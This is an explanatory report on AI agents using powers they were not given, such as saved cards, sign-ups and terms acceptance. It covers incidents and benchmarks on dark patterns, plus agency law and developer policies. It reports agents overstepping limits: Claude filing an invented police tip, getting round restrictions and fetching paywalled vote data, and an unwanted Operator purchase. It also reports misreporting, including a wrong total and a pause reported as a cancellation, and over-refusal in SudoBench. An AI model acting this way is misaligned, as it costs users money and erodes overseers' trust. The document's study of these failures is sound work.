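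Some cards also give rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can involve hundreds. If tasks took 200 responses each, and each response carried an independent 0.01% risk, about 2% of tasks would include at least one attempt, which is still far below the rates in most of the experiments. The reported rate includes only attempts that the monitoring caught.

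The same summary gives a much higher figure for a staged test, in which evaluators had written part of the material in advance. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Opus 4.6. These figures are not directly comparable with those from routine monitoring, because destroying things and getting round restrictions are different behaviours. Still, staged tests and routine monitoring can give very different results, even for one model.

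### Forms and paid data on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models acting on real websites and servers in ways nobody had intended. Some cases happened in tests and others in the company's own work. In the reported cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have, obtained data that was restricted or normally cost money, and ran commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

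Claude used a Philadelphia police form to submit an invented tip, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). Of these cases, this is the closest to an unwanted sign-up. An agent that sends a made-up statement to the police could also make false statements on a sign-up form.

Later that month, Curi and Isenstadt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* that Claude had obtained total vote counts from Georgia, which normally charges for them. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the model was collecting public data for an internal statistics project and that nobody had asked it to avoid the fee. Claude did not reach the voter registration system or change any records.

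Curi and Isenstadt report that both Anthropic and Georgia officials said Claude bypassed a paywall. Two days later, however, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) reported that the secretary of state's office disputed this and said the information was available on a free public site. If so, the state probably lost nothing, but Claude still did something nobody had asked it to do.

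According to Anthropic, the agent in Georgia avoided a payment it should have made or asked about. Operator made a payment it shouldn't have. Even when overreach doesn't directly cost the user money, it could put them in breach of a site's terms, for example if an agent avoids a fee while using their account.

Anthropic's report shows that agents overreach on live websites as well as in simulations. It doesn't show how often because, as Rijo points out, it omits both the number of incidents and the number of sessions Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches this behaviour.

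### From files to saved cards and contracts

An agent tidying a folder and one comparing prices both have to infer the limits of the job from a short request, so the experiments probably have some relevance to shopping. The table matches four of the tests with their nearest equivalents in a shop account.

| Situation in the test | Nearest equivalent in a shop account | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
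| The user asks only questions about code | The user asks for a price, and the agent orders | The order button usually mentions payment, which is a clearer warning |
| A colleague's login is within reach | The account has a saved card the user never mentioned | The login plainly belongs to someone else, while the card belongs to the user |
| The only route to the goal breaks a stated limit | The user forbids joining, but only members can see the price | The shop openly invites the agent to join |
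| An ordinary tool fails for a moment | Guest checkout fails, and the agent uses the saved card | The shop doesn't label the second route as more powerful |

Ordinary purchases may well be safer than the file experiments suggest, because developers train agents to ask before buying, though Operator did not always ask. The experiments are probably a better guide to actions that cost money without looking like purchases, such as starting a free trial or redeeming points. An agent may treat these as routine steps in a task, as the coding agents treated deleting a file. Shops also design their pages to encourage spending, a pressure that was absent from the file experiments.

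There is less evidence on contracts. In these experiments, the agent causes harm by what it does to files, records or messages. None of them tests whether an agent notices that it is accepting an arbitration clause by clicking, or whether it tells the user afterwards.

Any single percentage is also a poor guide to other settings. The same model, Sonnet 4.6, used a powerful tool too early in 1.5% of Parkinson and colleagues' scenarios and broke the limits in 66% of ScopeBench attempts. Figures for particular models go out of date quickly too. Parkinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, while Lim and Neo were already testing GPT-5.6 Terra.

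Even a low rate matters to someone who uses an agent every day. Suppose an agent takes an unwanted paid step in 1% of tasks, and a user gives it 200 tasks a year. If the tasks are independent, the user has an 87% chance of at least one such step that year. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 18%. The true rate for saved cards is unknown, and none of these studies can establish whether it is close to either 1% or 0.1%.

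SudoBench's design would suit a direct test. Researchers could give an agent the same shop account and product page twice, once asking it to buy the product and once asking only for the price. They would count the unwanted orders, trials and gifts, and the purchases the agent failed to make.

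## How web pages lead agents into charges and sign-ups

A shop's page layout can lead an agent to spend money when the agent had no plan to. A dark pattern is an interface designed to lead people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a basket that already contains a warranty. Dark patterns can cost the user money only because the connected account already lets the agent pay or accept terms. Unlike prompt injection, in which an attacker puts hostile instructions into the content an agent reads, dark patterns need no attacker, and their designers usually had human customers in mind.

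In a December 2025 test, agents fell for these designs about twice as often as people did. Newer models resist some of these designs better, but preselected options still mislead them.

### Four designs and the clicks that commit the user

A browsing agent reads a screenshot, the page's code, or a simplified version of the page that browsers produce for screen readers. A language model then chooses the next action, usually a click, and the cycle repeats. The agent has to work out which parts of the page reflect the user's request and which the shop added.

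Some shops add an extra item to the basket. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) describes an agent that was buying a gaming headset stand. Its basket also contained an item called "Packaging", and the total came to $928.20. The agent noticed both, attributed the high total to "quality materials" and clicked "Proceed to Checkout". In such cases the agent never has to click on the extra item, because the button that orders what the user wanted also commits the user to the extra item.

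Pre-ticked options also take effect when the agent places the order. Another agent in the study found express shipping already selected for a 3D printer, at almost $10. It called this "a bit pricey", guessed that it would want the printer quickly, and kept looking for the checkout. An agent that reads a pre-ticked renewal or monthly gift may likewise infer that the setting is standard, or that the user chose it. Refusing takes an extra click that the user didn't ask for.

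A prominent accept button can commit the user much earlier. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built a shop with a pop-up offering a free trial that would later charge the saved card. Clicking "continue" accepted the trial. The refusal, "I don't want benefits", appeared only after a click on "more options". An agent looking for a product may click "continue" because it infers that the button leads to the product.

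When a site makes cancellation difficult, an agent can fail to end a contract the user already has. It might accept an offer to pause the plan, see a message that the site has saved the changes, and wrongly report that it has cancelled. The charges then resume when the pause ends. Some companies take cancellations only by phone, which a browser agent cannot use.

### DECEPTICON: agents compared with people

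Cuvin and colleagues tested agents on 700 web tasks, each containing one dark pattern. They generated 600 on artificial shopping, booking and information sites and took the other 100 from archived copies of real websites. A careful agent could always avoid the pattern and still finish the task. On versions of the artificial sites built without the pattern, the agents completed at least 98.7% of tasks and never took the unwanted action.

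The agents fell for the dark patterns on the artificial sites in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts. OpenAI's o3, running in a product called Browser-Use, had the lowest rate, and GPT-4o had the highest. Claude Sonnet 4 fell for 68.3%, GPT-5 for 70.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 74.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 75.6%. On the real websites, the range was 55.0% to 71.4%.

The researchers also recruited 200 people and did not warn them about the patterns. The participants fell for 31.0% of the patterns on the artificial sites and 33.4% on the real ones. The table compares their results on the artificial sites with those of two of the agents.

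| Type of design | GPT-5 | o3 in Browser-Use | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sneaking (added items, pre-ticked extras, late fees) | 62.5% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Urgency (countdowns, low-stock messages) | 76.8% | 50.0% | 22.7% |
| Misdirection (prominent buttons, confusing wording) | 50.9% | 56.3% | 23.3% |
| Social proof (popularity messages, testimonials) | 88.6% | 60.0% | 17.7% |
| Obstruction (extra steps, difficult cancellation) | 95.9% | 85.7% | 44.0% |
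| Forced action (needless sign-ups, preselected premium options) | 65.0% | 66.7% | 33.8% |

People did little better than agents against sneaking, the type most likely to produce a surprise charge. A user who glances at the basket before approving an order may therefore miss the same extra item the agent missed. Agents did much worse than people against obstruction, but Cuvin and colleagues do not report results for difficult cancellation separately.

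More capable models did worse. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate rose from about 40% for the smallest model to 73.7% for the largest. This may be partly because the smallest model, which completed only 11.7% of tasks, often failed before it reached the trap. That explanation fits Gemini 2.5 Flash less well. Raising its reasoning limit from 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) to 16,384 increased the rate from 57.7% to 71.2%, even though task success fell from 38.5% to 26.9%. For o3, more reasoning made little difference.

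In one task, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up warned that one of them would soon sell out. When Gemini reasoned only briefly, it dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought a different air fryer. When it reasoned much more, it also closed the pop-up, but later treated the message as a possible sign of quality and bought the advertised air fryer.

Cuvin and colleagues tried two defences on four models. Adding definitions and examples of dark patterns to the agent's instructions lowered the average rate from about 75% to 63%. Warning the agent about the specific type of pattern on the site lowered it to about 46%. The second defence would probably work less well in practice, because the test assumed that the pattern was always identified correctly. Real models tested as detectors spotted the pattern at least once in only 63% to 73% of tasks.

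Some agents recognized that a page was manipulating them and still did what it prompted. One called a "HOT DEAL!" pop-up a pressured sales tactic, then decided that the product matched the request and clicked "ADD TO CART NOW!".

### TrickyArena: single patterns and combinations

Ersoy and colleagues released their study in October 2025. Their test environment, TrickyArena, has four artificial websites (a shop, a news site, a music service and a health portal) and 14 dark patterns that researchers can switch on separately. They tested six agents, all using GPT-4o, on 88 combinations of one task and one dark pattern, three times each.

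On average, the agents fell for the pattern 41.1% of the time. Skyvern did so most often (72.3%), followed by BrowserUse (69.3%), DoBrowser (46.2%), VisualWebArena (31.4%), WebArena (14.9%) and Agent-E (12.1%). Recordings showed that the weaker agents often got stuck at a pop-up or never reached the checkout, where they could have bought the unwanted warranty, so the low rates don't necessarily show that an agent resisted the pattern.

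Obstruction worked best, at 52.2%, and sneaking worked least well, at 33.9%, though sneaking still worked on Skyvern 74.1% of the time. Across the three agents that could easily switch models, the patterns worked 51.3% of the time with GPT-4o, 53.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study had no human comparison group, and its websites and agents differed from DECEPTICON's, so its 41% does not show that agents had improved or that its patterns were milder.

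When the researchers combined two, three or four patterns, agents completed fewer tasks and became more likely to fall for at least one pattern. Some patterns that had never worked alone began to work. BrowserUse, for example, ignored a political advertisement with a "donate now" button when it was the only pattern on a news site. After the researchers added three pop-ups, it clicked the button, although its task was only to retrieve the first sentence of an article.

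BrowserUse read the page's code without screenshots and could click items behind an open pop-up. The extra code may have distracted it, or it may have discarded the information that a pop-up was open. Ersoy and colleagues examined only two such cases in detail, so the cause is uncertain.

They also tried adding warnings to the user's request. The most specific warnings named the trap and explained how to avoid it, for example by removing the warranty before checkout. These cut the rate at which agents fell for the patterns by about 32%, to 43.0%. The test was small, with two scenarios. Users can write such a warning only if they already know about the trap.

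### Tests of newer models in 2026

Later studies built their own websites instead of repeating these experiments, so they test the same weakness without being strict replications.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (June 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 45 shopping tasks. In some tasks, the site added an unrequested donation to the basket or raised the total to 120% of the correct amount. GPT-5.1 was good at ignoring pop-ups and banners but consistently failed to catch inflated totals. It went on to the checkout even when instructed to compare the total with the item prices and stop if they did not match.

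*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents in shops that gave accurate information but steered customers towards certain products. Agents from five model families bought the product that best met the user's request in 78.6% of attempts without the steering and 17.3% with it. These results measure poor choices more than unwanted charges. When preselected add-ons and bundles were the only steering, GPT-5.6 Sol on its low reasoning setting chose the best product in 90% of attempts, down from 100%. Sponsored placement alone lowered the figure to 63.3%. The study did not cover difficult cancellation or items that a shop adds without any action by the agent.

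Stronger models did better in this study, the opposite of DECEPTICON's result. With all the steering on in the general shop, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best product in 51.7% of attempts on low reasoning and 90.0% on high. *SovereignPA-Bench* (July 2026) also found larger models more faithful to the user. Scoring may explain part of the disagreement. An agent that gets stuck can avoid the trap in DECEPTICON, but Li and colleagues count it as a failure if it buys nothing. The newer models may also be better. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol on high reasoning never found the best product when the shop had 2,112 products and used all the steering, though it succeeded in 90% of attempts without the steering.

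*Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most direct evidence on preselected choices. In each of its main tasks, an agent had to choose between a permission just large enough for the job, a broader one and a refusal. One task involved entering a payment password at a checkout. With no option highlighted or preselected, GPT6-Luna chose the right permission 88% of the time. Highlighting the broader permission reduced this to 64%, preselecting it to 46%, and doing both to 40%. GPT6-Luna still completed every task. The published figures combine the checkout with tasks such as sharing a photo, so the rate for payments alone could differ.

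Asking GPT6-Luna to work out the smallest sufficient permission before choosing raised its score from 40% to 98%. The same instruction left two Qwen models at 26% and 40%. Adding a second model that read only the text of the options, without seeing which one the page highlighted, brought all three models to at least 96%. This check was much less effective for the smaller Qwen model when a task needed two permissions.

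### Why finishing the task can conflict with refusing the charge

A pop-up often blocks the agent from doing what the user asked. Accepting may be the quickest way past it, and an agent that is good at getting past obstacles will often accept. With one dark pattern present, BrowserUse completed about 60% of its TrickyArena tasks, but in 77% of those it also fell for the pattern. Shi and colleagues note that buying the right product with an unwanted donation counts as both a success and a safety violation. A developer who measures only completed purchases would miss the donation and might favour the agent that makes it.

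Refusing too readily can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In *Don't Click That* (May 2026), Zhang, Hua and colleagues added a second model that checks each click before the agent makes it. They trained it with a penalty ten times as large for approving a deceptive click as for blocking a legitimate one. Without the checker, an agent called UI-TARS clicked something deceptive in 23.5% of tasks and completed 43.5%. A small checker stopped all the deceptive clicks, but completed tasks fell to 35.5%. A larger one allowed deceptive clicks in 1.5% of tasks and raised completion to 58.0%. The conflict between blocking deceptive clicks and completing tasks therefore depends partly on the checker's accuracy, and a better checker can improve both figures.

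### When a required acceptance is part of the task

Some acceptances are unavoidable, because a shop may refuse an order unless the customer accepts its terms of sale. The three options in the tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that an acceptance belongs to the task if the user's request cannot succeed without it and it grants no more than the request needs.

An agent first has to check whether acceptance is required. One agent in DECEPTICON was buying a Wi-Fi router when it reached a page of terms and conditions. It saw a close button that would have let it avoid the terms, but decided it had to accept them and ticked the box. TrickyArena's news site offered a trial in a pop-up, although readers could open an article labelled free without starting one.

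| What the page presents | What the user asked for | Part of the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary terms of sale, with no other way to order | Buy a router | Yes |
| Extra terms that the agent can close without losing the order | Buy a router | No |
| A request for the payment password for this order | Buy a router | Yes |
| A request to keep using the password for later orders | Buy a router | No |
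| A paid membership that is the only way to see a price | Find the price | No |

A request for a price does not cover buying a membership, even if the agent cannot see the price without one. The rules on actual authority lead to the same result for the same reason.

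## What an agent should do on finding a power it was not given

An agent that reaches a members-only price is usually technically able to join, since the page offers a way to sign up and the saved card will cover the fee. Whether it should join depends on what counts as permission. There are at least three standards for that, and they differ mostly on purchases the user never mentioned but would probably have wanted.

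### Three standards and five cases

Under the strictest standard, access never implies permission, so an agent may use a power only if the user has expressly allowed it. A second standard, taken from agency law, also allows steps incidental to the task. Under a third, the agent does what it predicts the user would approve. Good human assistants often work this way, and an agent that has read years of someone's mail may make these predictions well.

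| The request, and what the agent finds | Express permission only | Incidental steps allowed | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheapest eggs. The account has a saved card. | Don't order | Don't order, but fill a cart to see the fees | Order, if the user seems to want eggs |
| Buy a router. The shop requires customers to accept its terms of sale. | Ask about the terms | Accept ordinary terms | Accept |
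| Find a supplier's price. Only registered customers can see it, and registering is free. | Ask | Register, if the terms are ordinary | Register |
| Book a flight for a ski trip. The airline charges $35 for skis. | Ask | Pay, if the user said the skis are coming | Pay |
| Find an invoice. A $40 subscription that the user often uses is about to lapse. | Don't renew | Don't renew, but mention it | Renew |

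The strict standard works badly for the router, because asking users separately about terms they can't avoid gives them little real choice. Users also leave most of a task unstated, so an agent that needed explicit permission for every step would rarely finish anything.

Predicting whether the user would approve works badly in the egg case. Fowler was looking for eggs and had told Operator that it could fill a cart, so an agent could easily have predicted that Fowler would approve an order. Sellers can also influence these predictions. In the DECEPTICON experiments, an agent found a reason to keep the express shipping that the shop had preselected.

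Under the second standard, the agent looks for permission in what the user said and did, which is the sound part of the first standard. A saved card that came with the login is not evidence of that permission. Connecting the account is something the user did, but it shows only that the user wanted the task done there. Some cases remain hard under this standard. Paying $35 for skis on a $400 ticket seems incidental, while paying $350 probably doesn't, and no formula determines where to draw the line.

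### What agency law asks of a representative

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a representative has actual authority for an action, including an incidental step, only if they reasonably believe the principal wants it, based on what the principal said and did ("the principal's manifestations to the agent"). If the representative knows what the principal meant by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the representative's position would take it to mean.

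Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, illustrates the limits of what an instruction authorizes with the example of fixing some brakes. The instruction would clearly cover ordering the necessary parts but not opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology, although both have something to do with brakes.

A second example is closer to the $40 renewal. An administrative assistant buys the boss a $5 coffee and has the seller bill the boss, relying on a magazine article. According to Open Casebook, the assistant probably lacks actual authority, because the belief came from the article and not from anything the boss had said or done. The example leaves open whether the job itself implies some authority to fetch coffee. An agent that renews a subscription because similar customers usually renew is also relying on evidence that didn't come from the user. An agent that has read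 the user's message saying "I can't lose this app" has better evidence, though the message still isn't an instruction to pay.

However, a prediction about the principal's wishes can end authority. Under section 3.09, this happens when circumstances change so much that the representative should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If a user told an agent to renew a $40 subscription every year and the price rises to $90, the agent should ask before renewing, even though the user never withdrew the instruction.

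Under section 8.09, representatives must also act only within their actual authority and follow lawful instructions. Section 8.11 adds a duty to make reasonable efforts to tell the principal facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the work. A bookkeeper who discovered that the office card could also buy airline tickets would have good reason to mention it. The law treats an AI agent as an instrument, so these duties are a model for good design rather than a legal obligation for the agent.

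### What OpenAI and Anthropic expect of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. OpenAI added principles for agents to it in September 2025, and the company's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to those principles in later updates, the latest on 18 August 2026. The notes compare an agent to a consultant who may act only with the client's explicit or implicit agreement on actions, subgoals and costs.

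Under the version from OpenAI (2025), the agent and the user should share an understanding of which subgoals the agent may pursue, how much money and time it may spend, and when it must stop for approval. The agent may not exceed these limits even when it believes that doing so would serve the user better, which rules out the prediction standard. If it can't finish within the limits, or could do much better outside them, it should tell the user and ask.

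Within the limits, an agent can still act on its prediction of what the user wants. It should assume that the user has the goals of an ordinary, reasonable person and avoid asking trivial questions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly calls for agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling effects on the real world. The Model Spec lists spending money first among those effects. Agents should keep such effects to a minimum and choose steps that are easy to reverse, preferably without the user's help.

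In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks an agent to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking, the agent lists the flights, hotel and transfers, proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether this is right. The user had never mentioned $4,000. The agent predicted that the user would accept that figure, and a yes would authorize the agent to spend it. The question would be better if it included whether the bookings are refundable.

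Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, from January 2026, relies less on fixed rules and more on the model's judgement. It holds Claude to the standards of a conscientious professional, which include staying within what people have asked and authorized it to do, using its access responsibly and being honest about mistakes. Claude should also avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. As in section 3.09, the agent may have to refrain from an action because it predicts that those people would prohibit it.

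Under the constitution, Claude should also try to avoid delays on long tasks by finding a way to ask someone its question, making its choices clear and reversible, and continuing to work in the meantime. Pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay before a potentially destructive action. A $15 membership is neither destructive nor high-stakes, so the general duty to stay within authorization has to cover it. OpenAI's wording applies more directly to small purchases.

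Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and the overreach that both companies have reported shows how far a model's behavior can depart from what was intended.

### What current products require before a purchase

Products differ in whether the agent asks first, hands the last step to the user, or cannot buy at all.

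ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers, applies the sound part of the strict standard. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT should ask before taking actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment. If the user has left, it pauses. Permission to open a website is separate from approval for such actions, so a user who allows a shop's site hasn't approved an order there.

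ChatGPT Wallet, a newer feature that OpenAI began offering to some US subscribers on 13 November 2026, requires stronger proof. The user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, does not list renewal terms among the details the user reviews. For a free trial, the user would learn little from a total of $0.

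According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, its browser agent may hand the final step to the user when a task involves finalizing a payment, accepting terms of service or creating an account. If the user presses the button, it is harder to dispute who clicked. But Google does not guarantee this handoff. It warns that the agent could buy something without permission, and it holds the user responsible for the agent's mistakes, including purchases.

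Anthropic's browser extension has the most restrictive approach in one of its modes. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, Claude must ask before departing from a plan the user has approved, and it cannot make purchases or create accounts at all. A ban like this prevents the egg order, but it also prevents the router order, which the user did ask for.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes permission levels for connected apps, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and purchases may need extra review. A user who picks "Allow all actions" for a shop's app has turned off a check but hasn't asked the agent to buy anything, so the limits of the agent's task don't change.

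### A procedure for the agent

The second standard, the duty to report and the developers' rules together suggest what an agent should do when it finds dormant authority:

1. Notice the power. Signs include a saved card, a "Redeem" button, a trial offer, or a box stating that the user may bind a company.
2. Do not test it. A trial click can itself place an order or accept terms.
3. Check whether the task requires it, which means asking whether the user's request can succeed without it.
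4. If the request can succeed without it, continue that way, even if the other route is slower.
5. If it cannot, and the step is more than incidental, ask the user. State the amount, whether it recurs, who receives the money and which terms come with it.
6. Tell the user that the power exists, whether or not the task needed it.

The first step, noticing that a person should decide, is harder than it looks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking. For current AI systems, the paper argues, this zone covers nearly everything that doesn't trigger a safety filter. Starting a membership trial doesn't trigger one. The paper recommends that agents recognize when a technically safe request is ambiguous enough to need a person's decision.

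The second step also applies when an agent suspects it is in a test. Under the Model Spec, it should assume its actions have real effects unless someone has told it otherwise.

For the fifth step, agency law has a useful standard for what makes consent count. When a representative needs consent to something that would otherwise breach a duty of loyalty, the American Law Institute requires them to act in good faith, disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement, and deal fairly. The consent must concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course. "Continue with sign-up?" would fail that test. In the earlier membership example, an adequate question might read:

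> The shop shows this price only to members. Joining is free today, but from 1 February the shop would charge your saved card $15 a month until you cancel. Under the terms, disputes go to private arbitration, but you can opt out by email until 31 January. Should I join, or look for the price elsewhere?

No reply means no. An agent that treated silence as acceptance would be doing to its user what negative-option sellers do to their customers.

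An agent can usually wait until its final report to tell the user about the power. One sentence is enough, such as "This account can also place orders on your saved card; I didn't use it." The agent should tell the user sooner if the power is large, such as an unlimited cloud billing account. It should not repeat the notice every time, or the user will stop reading it.

### Powers that belong to an employer or a relative

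Sometimes the user cannot authorise the agent to use the power. Suppose an employee asks an agent to look up the price of some software, and the agent finds that the work account can add paid licences. The employee's approval is enough to add them only if the employer lets that employee buy software. Agency law similarly lets a representative appoint human helpers only with the principal's actual or apparent authority.

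The agent should therefore ask whether the employee may approve the purchase and, if not, who can. It shouldn't contact the finance department on its own initiative. Similarly, the Model Spec doesn't allow an agent helping a user with a difficult colleague to message that colleague unprompted.

Workplace versions of these products add some protection. In company workspaces, OpenAI doesn't offer the "Always allow" option for these app approvals. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents that staff build there need human approval by default before writing data, but the person who builds the agent can change that setting, even if they have no authority over the budget the agent can reach.

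Families rarely have written rules. An adult daughter might ask an agent to check whether her father's prescription is ready, using an account that can also start automatic refills on his card. If he has only let her check on orders, she can't approve the refills. In a shared shop account, the agent should use the card of the person who asked for the purchase, even if the shop has preselected someone else's. A representative may not use the principal's property for a third party's purposes, and an agent should take the same care with a spouse's card.

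### The $40 renewal

Suppose an agent looking for an invoice finds a $40 yearly subscription that will lapse tonight. The agent is 95% sure the user wants to renew. The renewal is non-refundable, asking takes one minute of the user's time, and the user values that time at $30 an hour.

| | Renew without asking | Ask first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average cost of one decision | 5% × $40 = $2.00 | $0.50 |
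| Cost of 100 such decisions | $200 | $50 |

Asking costs a quarter as much as renewing without asking, as long as the user answers in time. Renewing without asking becomes cheaper if the user's time is worth more than $120 an hour or if the agent is more than 98.75% sure. It also becomes cheaper if the user can get a full refund with ten minutes' work, because its average cost then falls to 5% × $5, or $0.25.

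Authorization depends on what the user has decided, and the 95% is an estimate of what they would decide. If permission depended on this calculation, the agent would gain the right to spend whenever a shop improved its refund policy. If the user had written last week, "Renew it for up to $40 if you can't reach me", the agent could renew, even though the card, the price and the 95% estimate would be unchanged.

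There are practical reasons to distinguish predicted consent from actual consent. If an agent makes 100 renewals, each with 95% confidence that the user would agree, about five will be for users who would have refused, and the agent can't tell in advance which five. Those users learn of the charge only after paying it. The 95% estimate may also be wrong. If the true figure is 80%, the average loss is $8, and nobody will discover the error as long as the agent doesn't ask. The user bears the loss from the agent's estimate, quite possibly with no claim against the agent's provider.

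This rule sometimes costs the user money. If the user is on a plane and rejoining later costs an extra $10, letting the subscription lapse costs 95% × $10, or $9.50 on average, against $2 for renewing. An agent that respects authorization will do worse here than one that guesses. That loss is worth accepting because it lets people connect an account without wondering what the agent will guess next, though someone who disagrees can give standing instructions.

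### When users approve without reading

Requiring the user to approve every commitment works only if the user reads the requests, and people who see many prompts often stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not show that users approve without reading, because most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

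In a more worrying test, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to Anthropic figures reported by Hyrax, a site for software developers. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall over the session.

The checker cannot replace the user's decision about a purchase, because it can detect that a command would destroy files but not whether the user wants a $15 membership. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a sensible arrangement for the extension's automatic mode, in which a safety review blocks risky actions and Claude then looks for a safer route or asks the user.

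Hyrax also relays that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections may reflect a preference for a different technical approach, but people do seem to read plans. An agent may therefore do better to ask about the likely commitments in one question at the start, as in the London example, and interrupt later only for something new. OpenAI's Model Spec also warns that needless confirmations can train users to approve everything. None of this evidence involves payments. A prompt that names a price may get more attention than one that shows a line of code, but nobody has shown how much more.

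Users may also want to stop approving each purchase. In *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*, Ortutay and Sweet (2026) report that Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, expects people to approve most agent purchases at first. After a thousand approvals, he imagines the agent asking, "Do you want me to just not check?" A user who says yes has given real authorization, but the question is too vague to establish what it covers. Past approvals are good evidence only about similar purchases, so a thousand approved orders of nappies reveal little about whether the user would approve a plane ticket. The agent should ask for permission to make a specific type of purchase, such as "nappies from this shop, up to $60 a month, until June".

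### Absent users and excessive caution

Users who are asleep or travelling will miss some deadlines. An agent can reduce the damage by looking for deadlines early, asking through a channel the user checks, and preparing everything except the final click. It can also ask for a conditional instruction before the user leaves. If none of this works, the agent should let an ordinary offer lapse.

It is harder to say what an agent should do in a serious emergency. The second Restatement of Agency, from 1958, allowed a representative who couldn't reach the principal to do what seemed necessary to prevent substantial loss, if the situation was unforeseen and the loss concerned interests in the representative's charge. An agent that manages a company's web addresses might rely on this rule to renew one after a billing failure, though a scheduled renewal is hardly unforeseen. The rule would not cover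 an agent that was only looking for an invoice, because the addresses are not in its charge. OpenAI's rule against exceeding the task limits has no emergency exception, which is probably safer for consumer agents because sellers describe so many ordinary offers as urgent.

An agent can also be too cautious. In SudoBench, models that correctly identified who had authority still failed to carry out many permitted requests. The procedure above should add few questions to a normal purchase, since a request to buy a router at a stated price already covers payment and the shop's ordinary terms. An agent that asks about each separately misreads the request, as does one that joins the membership.

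### After a mistaken purchase

An agent that finds it has bought something without permission should stop and tell the user at once. It should tell the user what it bought, from whom, for how much, whether the charge recurs, and the deadline to cancel. It should take these details from the receipt, since an agent can misreport even the total, as Operator did after buying eggs.

Cancelling is usually the user's decision, because it may carry a fee or affect other orders. If the shop allows free cancellation for only a few minutes and the user doesn't answer, the agent has a good case for cancelling only what it ordered. It should not try to make up for the loss in another way, such as by returning a different item.

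Until the user decides, the agent should not use the goods or membership, since doing so could count as approval. It should keep the confirmation email, the terms and the record of the original request, which the user may need in a dispute. If it helps the user write to the bank, it should describe what happened without calling the charge theft. If the user decides to keep the eggs, that approves one order and does not permit the agent to place another.

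## How to audit accounts for unused financial and legal powers

A user can look for dormant authority before an agent finds it, using only a sheet of paper and the settings pages of their own accounts. Few people do even part of this. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 214 people whose Google settings listed the outside services they had connected. 67% had authorized at least one third-party app, and 79% said they rarely or never reviewed their apps. After looking at the list, 95% wanted a reminder to review it at least once a year.

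The survey predates today's AI agents and covers only Google. A list of connected apps also leaves out browser logins and saved cards, so reviewing the list is only the start of an audit.

### The audit in seven steps

1. List every account the agent can use and every browser profile it can operate.
2. For each account, write down what it can buy, renew, give away, sign or accept.
3. Trace which accounts can open others, and add those to the list.
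4. Record the second check on each power, such as a one-time code, and where that check arrives.
5. Estimate the most that each power could cost in 30 days, and whether the user could get the money back.
6. Remove the power, limit it or keep it.
7. Set a date to repeat the audit.

The first step requires checking several places. The agent's settings show the apps it connects to, and each service's security page shows which outside programs hold a token. Neither shows the sites where the agent's browser is still logged in. To find those, the user has to open each browser profile and visit the sites, because each profile keeps its own cookies, saved passwords and sometimes payment cards.

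Searching old mail for "verify your address", "receipt" and "free trial" turns up many forgotten accounts. A thesis from ETH Zurich, *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, proposes automating this search, using a person's email archive and the data exports that privacy laws require companies to provide.

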